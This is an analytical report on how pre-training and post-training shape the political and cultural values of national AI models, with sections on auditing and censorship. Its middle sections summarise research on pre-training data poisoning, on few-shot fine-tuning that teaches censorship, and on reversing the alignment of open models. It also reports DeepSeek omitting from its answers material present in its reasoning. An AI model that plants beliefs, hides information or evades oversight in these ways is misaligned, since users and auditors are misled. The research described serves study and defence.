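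The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was a mistake. The researchers asked the models which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options, and based their main results on the 31 scenarios where the two questions usually produced consistent answers.

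They report log-odds, where 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour and +3 about 20 to 1. The Chinese models scored as follows in English:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral, and post-training gave it a strong preference for China. This preference was especially strong against the United States and Japan, and much weaker against Indonesia. The other three ended near neutral or slightly against China. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

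Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, but that conclusion is too strong for these data. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from their maker's country, but if each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. GLM's base model behaved so differently from the other base models that the researchers suspect its training already included instructions and answers. They also acknowledge that base models may have leanings that multiple-choice questions do not reveal.

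That last possibility is worth taking seriously because a base model can write as a Chinese diplomat or as an American one, and its average answer may be neutral even though it can express both outlooks. Post-training could then select one outlook that the corpus had supplied. The base models also show traces of the corpus. All six that reliably answered the questions were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. This fits the slant that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web text, though most of the differences are small compared with Qwen's change of 3.06.

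DeepSeek built both its general assistant, V3, and its reasoning model, R1, on the same base model, which allows a different comparison. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square protests, keeping only those that three American models did not treat as unsafe but that R1 would not answer properly. R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and recited the official position in 97% of these cases, and refused in the rest.

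V3 responded in one of these ways to only 13.4% of the same prompts. Shared pre-training cannot explain that gap, so the likely cause is post-training. But the size of the gap is misleading, because the team selected prompts on which R1 had failed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a difference in the same direction in a small test without that selection. R1 passed none of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese, while the earlier DeepSeek Chat passed five.

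DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Four started from Chinese Qwen models and two from American Llama models. Each of the six gave censored answers to at most 0.3% of the prompts, with little difference between the Qwen and Llama groups. Chinese pre-training evidently does not produce censored answers by itself, and neither does learning to reason from R1's examples, which probably included very few on the subjects of these prompts.

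A few examples can be enough to make a model censor its answers. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on 1,000 reasoning examples with some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. With ten of those answers, the model censored its answers to 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell. Qwen is itself a Chinese model, so it may have been easier to push in this direction. The method was also imprecise, because the censorship spread to other sensitive subjects that the added examples had not covered.

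The service around a model can complicate all such comparisons. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to two versions of R1. One version's answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon did not. Yet Naseh and colleagues report that R1's censorship persists when people run the model on their own machines. Anyone testing a national model should therefore record which version they used and who ran it.

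*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains why the difference between fine-tuning and an external filter matters. An operator can remove a filter without changing the model, but fine-tuning alters the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is wrong to picture it as a detachable layer over a neutral core.

There is also evidence that DeepSeek's model leaves information it has learned out of its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the model's written reasoning with its final answers and found that the answers omitted material on governance, civic rights and public protest that appeared in the reasoning. If filtering had thoroughly removed these subjects from the pre-training corpus, the model would have had little information about them to include in its reasoning.

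There is strong evidence that post-training caused DeepSeek's refusals and recited statements, and Qwen's preference for China. The evidence is weaker for the generally favourable tone of answers about China, because training Llama 2 on state-scripted news also produced that tone.

### What the corpus has to supply

Post-training can select among outlooks a model has already learned, but its datasets may contain little that would teach the model a new culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much cultural material each training stage provides by using a language model to label 5.6 million items from public datasets. They defined cultural content broadly, to cover food, holidays, social rules, opinions and stereotypes.

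| Stage | Dataset | Items labelled | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65% |
| SFT | Dolci Instruct | 1.5 million | 12% |
| Preference optimization | UltraFeedback | 62,000 | 18% |
| Training to reason | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

The cultural share of the data falls between pre-training and SFT mainly because of the choice of subjects. Mathematics made up 42% of the labelled SFT items and almost 90% of the reasoning items. But even within the humanities and arts, the cultural share fell from 88% in pre-training to 49% in SFT. The share also depends on how the data is collected. Volunteers in many countries wrote the Aya dataset for SFT, and 68% of it was cultural.

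These figures probably overstate the decline. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from the pre-training corpus but only the users' requests from the later datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request. They also took up to 10,000 documents from each language other than English, which gave small languages far more weight than they have in the full corpus.

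The label is uncertain because people disagree about what counts as cultural. Three annotators checked a sample in each of seven language varieties. Their agreement about culture ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with the human majority was only 0.11 in traditional Chinese. A fall from 65% to under 1% is too large for labelling errors to explain, but the gap between 12% and 18% may mean little.

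The team then tested two ways to use the labels when post-training a 3.35-billion-parameter model. They first took an already fine-tuned version and trained it further on only the cultural examples from a translated SFT dataset. Its score on NormAd, a test of judging behaviour by a country's social rules, rose by only 0.2 points. Its score for knowledge of everyday life in different countries fell by 0.8 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5.

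The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the whole dataset, adding labels for culture, place, subject and task to many of the examples. The NormAd score was 73.4, 8 points higher than after training on the same data without labels, and the score on a test of social stereotypes was 6 points higher. Performance in mathematics did not decline, but the score for knowledge of everyday life still fell by 1 point.

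These results suggest that labels helped the model use what it had learned but did not add missing facts. The team did not vary the pre-training corpus, so the results do not prove the claim in the study's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural text a model needs, or how much it forgets during post-training.

Post-training is therefore better when a government wants to change a model's stance on a named issue, decide when it should stay neutral, or set which of two familiar principles takes priority. A few thousand examples may be enough, and the developer can check which views they favour. Post-training is less suited to teaching customs, history and local arguments that the base model has barely encountered. The scholars who wrote 2,800 answers on Islamic ethics could build on a model that had presumably been trained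 on a great deal of text about Islam. The same number of examples about a small people's customs would have to teach both the customs and the attitude towards them.

Before a national project collects any preferences, it can test the base model's knowledge of the culture. If the model can explain a custom but does not follow it in its advice, fine-tuning is the natural remedy. If it cannot explain the custom, it needs training on more text about it, probably through continued pre-training.

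## Whether early data choices can be undone

A government may want to reverse a choice of training text, whether it made the choice itself or inherited it with someone else's model. Reversal can mean that post-training changes what the model says, that this change survives further training, or that the original influence is gone from the model's parameters and not just hidden there, able to return later. Evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the others, since a model could stop expressing a view after a few hundred examples and still relearn it unusually fast.

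### The compression argument for elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known argument that the effects of pre-training outlast those of post-training. The argument is based on elasticity, the reported drift of fine-tuned models back towards their pre-training behaviour.

Their explanation starts from data compression. A program that gives a token probability $p$ can store it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. Lowering the training loss therefore means finding a shorter code for the training text. A model has limited capacity, so it gets the shortest code overall by fitting the largest body of text best. Ji and colleagues compare the model to a region that gets the most from its money by investing in its one big city, the pre-training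 corpus, before its villages, one of which is the fine-tuning data.

From this they derive a relation between the size of a dataset and how far the model moves away from it when someone trains the model on a little extra text:

$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\cdot\Delta_{\text{pre}}\;\approx\;|D_{\text{fine}}|\cdot\Delta_{\text{fine}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the amount of data, and $\Delta$ is the rise in the KL divergence between the model's output and that data. Two springs joined end to end behave the same way, because the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

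If the pre-training corpus has 1 trillion tokens and the fine-tuning set has 1 billion, the corpus is 1,000 times larger. If the extra training moves the model 0.0001 away from the corpus, then under this relation it would move the model 0.1 away from the fine-tuning set. What the model learned in fine-tuning would erode 1,000 times as fast as what it learned in pre-training.

The theorem gives this ratio only up to a constant, which could be large. In the published proof, the ratio is the relative size of the datasets divided by $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ describes how unevenly probability is spread over possible texts. If $\alpha$ were 10, the ratio in the example would be 10 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. Ji and colleagues did not measure this distribution, and they name it as the main theoretical limitation of their work. Some projects also use less pre-training data relative to fine-tuning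 data than the example does; the largest K2 model had about 46 tokens of pre-training for each token of supervised fine-tuning.

A more basic problem is that the theorem treats all the text as if the model compressed it at once, whereas real training has an order, and the latest text often has more influence. Tice and colleagues found that documents added at the end worked nearly as well as eleven times as much text spread throughout training, which a theory based only on quantity cannot explain.

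### What the elasticity experiments measured

One of the two predictions Ji and colleagues tested was resistance, meaning that a model moves back towards its starting point more easily than it moves away. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on the later copies' answers, and vice versa. The later copies, which were moving backwards, had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. Some of the gap may come from the answers themselves, because some texts are easier for any model to predict.

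The other prediction was rebound, in which a model returns faster the further fine-tuning has moved it. The team trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first round started with better scores, but their scores fell faster in the second round before levelling off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. The pattern also appeared with DPO and, for the film reviews, in a model with 72 billion parameters.

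These results show that a small amount of contrary training can undo a larger amount of earlier fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that the model tends to return to what it learned from the corpus, because the second round of training taught the opposite behaviour and would have lowered scores even without such a tendency. Training on neutral text is a better test, but the evidence from it is mixed. Unrelated fine-tuning removed most of the effect of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents on animal welfare, while the model that Baines and colleagues trained on a fictional charter still mostly followed the charter. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that, because of the cost, they did not test elasticity systematically across the whole of pre-training and alignment.

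### A rival explanation from 2026

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, saw the same kind of reversal in their own experiments on safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment, but they explain it differently. In their account the pull depends on the model's present answers and not directly on the size of its corpus. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the others, the pull is

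$$F=-a\,N_a+(1-a)\,N_b$$

where $a$ is the probability that the model gives the taught kind of answer. $N_a$ measures how narrow those answers are: it is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. $N_b$ is the same measure for all other answers. A negative $F$ is a pull away from what the model was taught.

Suppose a model gives the taught answer 90% of the time and always opens it with the same word, so that $N_a$ is 1. Its other answers open with one of ten equally likely words, so $N_b$ is 0.1. Then $F$ is −0.89. If the taught answers also had ten equally likely openings, $F$ would be only −0.08. On this theory, a value taught by training a model to recite one official sentence would be easy to dislodge. A value taught through varied examples should last longer, and the team's experiments with more and less diverse safety data were consistent with that.

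The formula also works in the other direction. If a model almost never gives the taught answer, $F$ is positive and pulls the model towards that answer. Ji and colleagues found something similar when they reversed their film-review experiment, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second. A strong bad habit should therefore be as reversible as a good one. This would help a government that wants to correct a model, and it undermines the idea that pre-training has a permanent advantage.

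*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples. It attributes more of the reversion to examples whose answers differ greatly from what the aligned model would predict. If that is right, a developer who updates a national model for an unrelated purpose could protect its values by screening the new data for such examples.

### Early influences that outlast post-training

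Experiments that deliberately tamper with pre-training data give more direct evidence that its influence can survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, three of the four kinds of planted text still had a measurable effect, and one had an effect even at 0.001% of the corpus.

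The planted text most relevant to values was meant to change the model's beliefs for every user. It favoured one of two products, or the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. The team covered 100 such comparisons and held back some wordings of each for testing. After post-training, models trained on this text still favoured the planted answers more than models trained without it.

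The kind of planted data that did not persist was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. The post-training data included safety examples that taught the opposite, but presumably contained little or nothing about the planted products and rivers. Early influences therefore seem to last when later training doesn't address them. A model's view of a famous territorial dispute is fairly easy to correct, since any national project will think to write examples about it, but a false story about a minor politician could survive for as long as nobody knows to look for it.

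These results are limited because Zhang and colleagues used only about 5% of the text in a full pre-training run, and their planted text imitated conversations with an assistant. Ordinary articles might have less effect. They also measured which answer a model assigned a higher probability, and a small shift can change that measure without changing what most users see.

### Why long pre-training makes fine-tuning harder

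Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found another drawback of extensive pre-training. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pre-training. The base model kept improving as it trained on more text. But after instruction fine-tuning, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pre-trained on 1.5 trillion.

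The cause of this result was closer to fragility than to early values hardening with time. In smaller models that the team trained from scratch, random parameter changes of a fixed size did more damage the longer pre-training had lasted. Fine-tuning also changes parameters, so it destroyed more of what a heavily trained model had learned. Smaller updates reduce the damage, but they also limit how much the model can learn. The study measured skills and not values, so a government can conclude only that correcting a heavily trained model may damage more of its abilities, not that the correction will fail.

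It also suggests that greater sensitivity to any change could explain one of Ji and colleagues' results. They found a steeper fall after contrary training in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training, and took it as evidence of a stronger pull towards the corpus. TinyLlama is about the size of OLMo-1B, and the versions they compared had 2 to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training.

Most national models are probably safe from this problem for now. OLMo-1B's performance began to decline at around 2,500 training tokens per parameter, while TildeOpen was trained on about 67. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The risk is greater for small models that developers train for a very long time so that the models can run cheaply on phones or in schools.

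### How far modest training moves an open model

Further training easily changes what a model says on particular issues. Bhatia and colleagues showed this in their experiments on stances, and the experiments on censored answers about Taiwan showed it too.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored two open models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), on ten broader values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, security and power. Supervised fine-tuning moved the 20 scores by 0.17 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DPO generally moved them less.

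*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026), a study by researchers at eBay, seems to show the reverse. The researchers asked two open assistants to decide whether a platform should remove or allow posts, then tried to impose a stricter or a looser policy. An instruction to be stricter about medical claims changed only 10% of Llama 3.1's earlier decisions to allow a claim, and fine-tuning with LoRA raised this to 45%. With a stricter policy on hate speech, an instruction alone changed 48% of such decisions, but fine-tuning on 1,500 examples changed only 21%. In the other model, Mistral, fine-tuning did worse than an instruction every time.

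The study by Barreto and colleagues shows that instructions are an unreliable way to impose a policy, but it is poor evidence that fine-tuning fails. They read the results as prior training resisting a legitimate change of policy, but their measure counts every post that the model first allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy, including posts that the stricter policy would also allow. After the fine-tuning on hate speech, Llama removed 75% of the hateful posts and 79% of the offensive posts it had previously allowed, but only 5% of those labelled as neither. A rule against slurs and offensive language should produce roughly that result. A shortage of training examples also weakens some of the medical results.

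### Easy to correct, easy to remove

If a few thousand examples can correct a model's values, a similar number can reverse the correction. How much this matters depends on who has the model's parameters. If the developer keeps them private, only the developer and customers it allows to fine-tune the model can change them. Once a national project publishes its model, anyone can download it, train it on contrary answers and release the result under a similar name, and the project cannot recall the copies. Ji and colleagues warn that easy ways to reverse alignment would change the balance between attackers and defenders of open models.

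Pre-training offers some, but uneven, protection against later changes to a model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on the missing subject, but the good examples in Tice and colleagues' corpus did not protect their models against fine-tuning on bad advice. An outsider can bring out a tendency with a few examples, but has to supply missing knowledge in full. A government therefore can't rely on pre-training to protect its model's values from outsiders.

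### Whether the old influence leaves the parameters

A model that gives a corrected answer may still be able to give the old one, and it has no separate layer of values that a developer could remove and inspect. Lin suggests finding out what a round of fine-tuning changed by comparing the model's behaviour with and without that round, while keeping any external filters the same.

Huang and colleagues found signs that earlier training leaves a trace. They aligned models, used other training to weaken that alignment, and then aligned them again. The second alignment was faster than the first in all three of their settings, even though the models' visible behaviour had deteriorated in between. They call this the rehearsal priming effect. They showed it for fine-tuning over limited periods, but there is no obvious reason why a slant from pre-training would leave a weaker trace.

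Relearning speed could also be used to test whether a view has been removed. Suppose a new government has tried to train its predecessor's view of a civil war out of the national model. Auditors could fine-tune a copy of that model, and a comparable model that had never learned the view, on the same few examples of it. If the national model learned the view much faster, the correction had only hidden it. Finding the comparison model would be the hard part, because it should otherwise be identical to the national model.

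The only certain way to remove a text's influence from a model is to return to a copy saved before the model saw the text and retrain without it. This is simple for values added in post-training, because the developer only has to return to the saved base model. Removing values learned from the pre-training corpus means repeating some or all of pre-training, unless the model saw the text late and someone kept a copy from just before.

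Undoing a filter means teaching the model what the filter removed, rather than making it unlearn something. If one government deleted a period of history from the corpus, its successor would have to teach the model that history, and a few hundred example answers would cover only a small part of it.

### Trying the cheapest method first

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose that developers stop treating training as the default way to change a model's values. They arrange the methods by cost:

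1. Instructions in the prompt.
2. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
3. Supervised fine-tuning or DPO.
4. Continued pre-training on selected text.

A developer works down the list of methods until the value has shifted by more than a set threshold, and uses continued pre-training only if the other methods fail. The team based the threshold on typical differences between national populations in the World Values Survey.

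Instructions were enough for 12 or 13 of the 20 combinations of model and value (two of the paper's tables disagree about one combination). The method selected reasoning for two and fine-tuning for four or five. Only one combination, the value of tradition in Qwen 2.5, reached the last step.

Even the case of tradition is doubtful. Supervised fine-tuning moved Qwen's tradition score by 0.227, which the team did not count as enough, yet it accepted a shift of 0.215 for another value when it checked its recommendations on a second dataset. The second check also assigned tradition to continued pre-training, but the listed results cover only instructions, reasoning and DPO. The procedure assigns continued pre-training, its last step, whenever the earlier steps fail, so the assignment does not show that continued pre-training would succeed.

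The check on the second dataset matched 14 of the 20 recommendations. Most of the mismatches favoured simpler methods. The team had recommended fine-tuning in five cases, but instructions were enough in four of them. In a separate demonstration, a prompt alone raised Qwen's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, although power was one of the values marked for fine-tuning.

These tests support trying simple methods first, but they used two small models, mainly English prompts, and answers to survey questions. Which method takes the least computation also depends on how many people use the model. By the paper's formulas, an extra token of reasoning takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations in a model with $N$ parameters, and a token of training takes about $6N$. If reasoning adds 500 tokens to each answer, 18,000 answers take as much computation as fine-tuning on 3 million tokens, and a national service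 could give more answers than that in an hour.

The list also leaves out how durable each method is. Instructions are the easiest to reverse, since anyone who runs the model can delete them. That may be acceptable to a ministry that controls its own chatbot, but one that publishes a model for schools and companies to adapt has a reason to choose a more expensive method, even when instructions would pass the test.

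### What a correction costs

TildeOpen's pre-training took about 750 GPU-hours per billion tokens. The table uses that rate to estimate the computing cost of corrections of different sizes, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour.

| Correction to a model like TildeOpen | Tokens | Computing cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | None | Almost nothing | None |
| Fine-tuning on careful example answers | 3 million | $5 | About 2 hours on one chip |
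| Short continued pre-training | 1 billion | $1,500 | 1 hour on 768 chips |
| Longer continued pre-training | 20 billion | $30,000 | 20 hours on 768 chips |
| Pre-training again from scratch | 2 trillion | $3 million | 81 days on 768 chips |

In every row except the last, people's time costs more than computing. The example answers on Islamic ethics, for instance, took scholars about a year. Any change to the base model also means repeating post-training and safety tests. A team that pre-trains from scratch must first revise its corpus and wait for time on a supercomputer.

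How quickly a model must be corrected depends on what has changed. A new law takes effect on a known date, and an operator can add its main points to the model's instructions that day, then fine-tune the model to apply them properly. Some of the model's assumptions will still reflect the old law. For example, if a country makes divorce easier, the model may state the new rules correctly but still advise couples as though divorce were a last resort.

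A change of government is a harder case, because the new ministers may disagree with the old ones about whether anything needs correcting. If each government can reset the model's values with a few thousand examples, the model's account of the country's history may change after every election. If the values come from the pre-training corpus and are hard to change, a government that has lost power keeps some influence over what citizens read from the model, possibly for years.

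Public opinion usually changes slowly, and a corpus reflects the change only after a long delay. If a corpus has equal amounts of text from each of the past 20 years, and opinion on some question reversed two years ago, nine tenths of the text comes from before the change. Adding newer text to the pre-training corpus would help only gradually, so the developer would have to give recent text more weight or correct the model in post-training.

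### Keeping a way back

Durability is useful when a model's values are right, but contempt for a minority could be as hard to remove as opposition to torture. A developer cannot know in advance which values a country will come to regret. The effects of mistakes, such as a filter that deleted the wrong documents, could be just as hard to undo.

Early data choices can be partly undone, because added documents can work well even at the end of pre-training. A project can train its base model on broad text, save a copy, and only then add the documents that carry national values. If the country later wants different values, the project can return to the saved copy and repeat only the later stages, which in the example above costs thousands of dollars, not millions. Each correction should start from that copy rather than from the last corrected model, because repeated changes to the same parameters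 may damage the model's abilities and leave traces of all the earlier values.

If the project saves a copy of the model before adding the documents, it can easily reverse its choice, while anyone who has only the finished model must counteract the effects of that training. Open projects such as Apertus could also publish the saved copy and the added documents. Other groups could then build a version with different values, and a later government could not discard the original unnoticed.

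## Who chooses the values and who can check them

A country that saves the base model can change the model's values later, but someone still has to choose the initial values. Many governments think this choice is theirs. They have good reasons not to leave it to foreign companies, but weaker reasons to make it without asking their citizens.

### The case for national choice

Foreign developers have in effect already chosen their models' values. Sobelman and Genkin (2025) point out in *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?* that English text is the easiest to collect, so even a multilingual model will mostly have an English-speaking outlook unless its developer works against this. Writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, they compare a Hebrew national model to the revival of Hebrew as a spoken language, and argue that Israel should not entrust its language, and the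 culture and morals it carries, to foreign models.

Sobelman and Genkin's main example is a chatbot, based on Google's Gemini, that Israel's judiciary plans to give to about 900 judges, registrars and assistants. They worry about its cost and about data leaving the country, but it also involves values, because a model that summarizes a custody dispute has to select which facts about the family the judge will see.

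There is also a democratic argument, because citizens can vote out a government but not a foreign company. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe how little most of the world contributes to the written principles that some companies use to train their models. One company drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and the work of AI laboratories for its principles. It covered other cultures with instructions such as preferring the answer least likely to offend "a non-western audience". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to let the public help write such principles, and it included only Americans.

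A more practical reason for governments to act is that companies earn little from serving small languages and customs. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *MODA's Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Has Added 20 Million Tokens* that it added text in and about Hakka, one of the country's national languages, to a public training corpus of more than 1.5 billion tokens. Even a country with a widely spoken language may be poorly served. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, so a model trained on the available Portuguese text will mostly learn Brazilian usage and customs. Portugal built its own model to ensure "linguistic and cultural sovereignty", according to *AMALIA* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

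Countries don't have to build everything themselves. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. It defines sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices, and favours smaller models fitted to national needs alongside access to the best foreign ones. Countries can also pool their efforts, as with Latam-GPT, an open model developed in Chile. *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026) says the model is meant to counter the linguistic biases and cultural limits of existing models across Latin America.

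Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. By that definition, a country that can test a foreign model, fine-tune it or refuse it already has some control over the values its citizens encounter. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned xAI's model Grok in early 2026 after it let users make sexualized images of real women and children without consent. Belli adds that governments often invoke sovereignty without saying how they will achieve it.

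### Disagreement within a nation

A nation's citizens do not share one set of values. Sobelman and Genkin want a model that supports Israel's "national narratives" as well as its culture and values. But about a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arabs, and many of them describe the country's founding very differently from the state. A model that presented the state's account as the nation's would favor some citizens' views over others'.

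According to the news agency Bernama, Malaysia's government wants AI grounded in "Malaysian values" and has said it will review a proposal for an Islamic AI system with the federal Islamic affairs department. More than a third of Malaysians are not Muslims. A separate, openly Islamic system would be easier to defend than a national model with the same content, because other citizens could use a different system.

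In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, people disagree even about an assistant's basic conduct. Of the respondents who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, some calling them censorship. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% did not. Of all respondents, 18% opposed models that push a view or show bias, but they complained of opposite biases, including a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and a "woke/liberal" one.

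These figures combine 75 countries, so they do not show how much of the disagreement is within individual countries. Other evidence suggests that a good deal of it is. For example, *Whose Norms?* found low agreement about situations from people's own country, and Chinese survey respondents split almost evenly over whether to give God the lowest possible importance.

Hardly anyone in the study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale asked for the values that national projects tend to emphasize. Five people wanted a devout model, two wanted a loyal one and one wanted a model that honours elders. This is weak evidence that people don't care about such values, because the respondents were English-speaking online workers writing a few sentences about an AI's character. But a government that says its citizens want a model with national values should ask them directly. Interpreting their answers would also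 be hard. When two people independently sorted a sample of the study's answers by value, their agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Who speaks for the nation in a corpus

A corpus of national text still has this problem, because it over-represents people who publish. The Hakka text came from a government council and consists mainly of official publications, such as poetry collections, schoolbooks and policy research, with some transcripts of speech. A planned Swedish national model will use editorially reviewed text "reflecting Swedish values and norms", according to *New initiative aims to give Sweden its own large-scale AI language model*, a page from the Swedish research programme WASP. Editorial review should make the text more accurate, but it will also give editors' values more weight than those of people who write only to friends or on forums.

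Governments also have their own motives. CSET lists three reasons states seek AI under national control: national interest, independence from foreign technology, and soft power. A model could serve all three without reflecting what citizens believe. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that non-democracies also want models that match their values, partly to control what models say, and warns that governments can use such capabilities for repression. Companies can also use the language of values with almost any partner. OpenAI promotes its programme for governments as building on "democratic AI rails", though the first official partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies.

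A ministry that controls a model's training corpus could decide how the model answers political questions. In *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence*, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation invites organizations to contribute text to a national model. The page links to an interview with the minister under a headline saying the model "will definitely know whose Crimea it is". Ukraine's position on Crimea is well founded, and most governments agree with it. But a ministry could also choose the model's answers to questions that divide its own citizens. Where state media already supply much of a language's text, few other sources would contradict those answers.

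These objections mean that a government cannot justify its choices by its nationality alone. It should be able to show whom it consulted, how it treated minorities and what it put into the model. The objections do not favour foreign companies, which have even less claim to speak for a country's citizens.

### What outsiders can inspect

A person can read a charter in an afternoon. Reading the 2,800 example answers on Islamic ethics would take about 93 hours at two minutes each, and reading a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 95,000 years at 300 tokens a minute, nonstop.

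Software makes a published corpus much easier to inspect, as Waight and colleagues' search for Chinese state articles showed. But a search finds only what the auditor thought to look for. It also misses documents that a filter removed before publication, so an auditor needs the unfiltered text or at least a sample of the removed documents.

| Choice | What a developer could publish | What an outsider could then do | What could stay hidden |
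|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | The final corpus | Search for known texts and read samples | Documents removed earlier |
| Filters | Blocklists, classifiers and removed text | Rerun the filter and count its mistakes | Unrecorded decisions about what to collect |
| Post-training examples | Example answers and preferences | Read a large share of them | Instructions to those who wrote or judged the answers |
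| Charter | The whole text | Dispute its principles | Whether the model follows it |

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, note that the policies, data and methods behind commercial models are often secret, and suggest releasing them at least to independent auditors. Another option is a public corpus with controlled access. Taiwan's ministry, for example, accepts applications from developers and researchers who want to use its training text.

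A published charter is easy to inspect but is weak evidence of how the model will behave. Some of the models trained on a fictional trading charter quoted it correctly and then broke it. People can also agree on a charter because its words are vague. Among Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents who asked for a truthful model, some wanted it to follow expert consensus, while others wanted it to give unpopular views that experts might reject. Two groups could approve the same charter but expect opposite answers about a vaccine.

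Auditors therefore have to test the model's answers as well. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests of political bias and suppressed information that work without the developer's cooperation. They say existing tests mostly cover one country, a left–right scale or a narrow set of topics. A wider test could show that a model avoids a subject, but not whether a filter, a set of examples or a hidden instruction was responsible. Outsiders would also need the base model to determine that, and a developer can release it without releasing the corpus.

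### Tools that also serve censors

In the same paper, Ball and Hackemann, two researchers in Munich, argue that methods for making models safe also help censors. Training that can stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. Making such training harder to get around therefore helps whoever controls it. They think the danger is growing because a few companies dominate the market and more people rely on AI for information. In a survey of six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

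Ball and Hackemann count two kinds of use as clear misuse: violating internationally recognized human rights, such as access to information, and serving a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. This definition works well for obvious cases, such as hiding the Tiananmen Square massacre. It helps less with Tilde's filter on Russian text. The filter restricted what the model could learn, but the company disclosed and explained it. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies draw the limits of free speech differently.

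They compare three places to intervene by cost and depth. Filtering pre-training data is the most expensive and goes deepest, and post-training is second on both. Controls on the running system, such as hidden instructions or a filter on answers, are the cheapest and most superficial. Changes to Grok's instructions were apparently enough to move it towards Elon Musk's political views, and some of those changes also led it to praise Hitler.

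The later stages are more useful to a censor who wants quick results. A few examples can teach a model to censor a subject, as the experiment with answers about Taiwan showed. Chinese regulators reportedly expect companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, roughly half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A company can update this list whenever the official line changes, without waiting for a new model.

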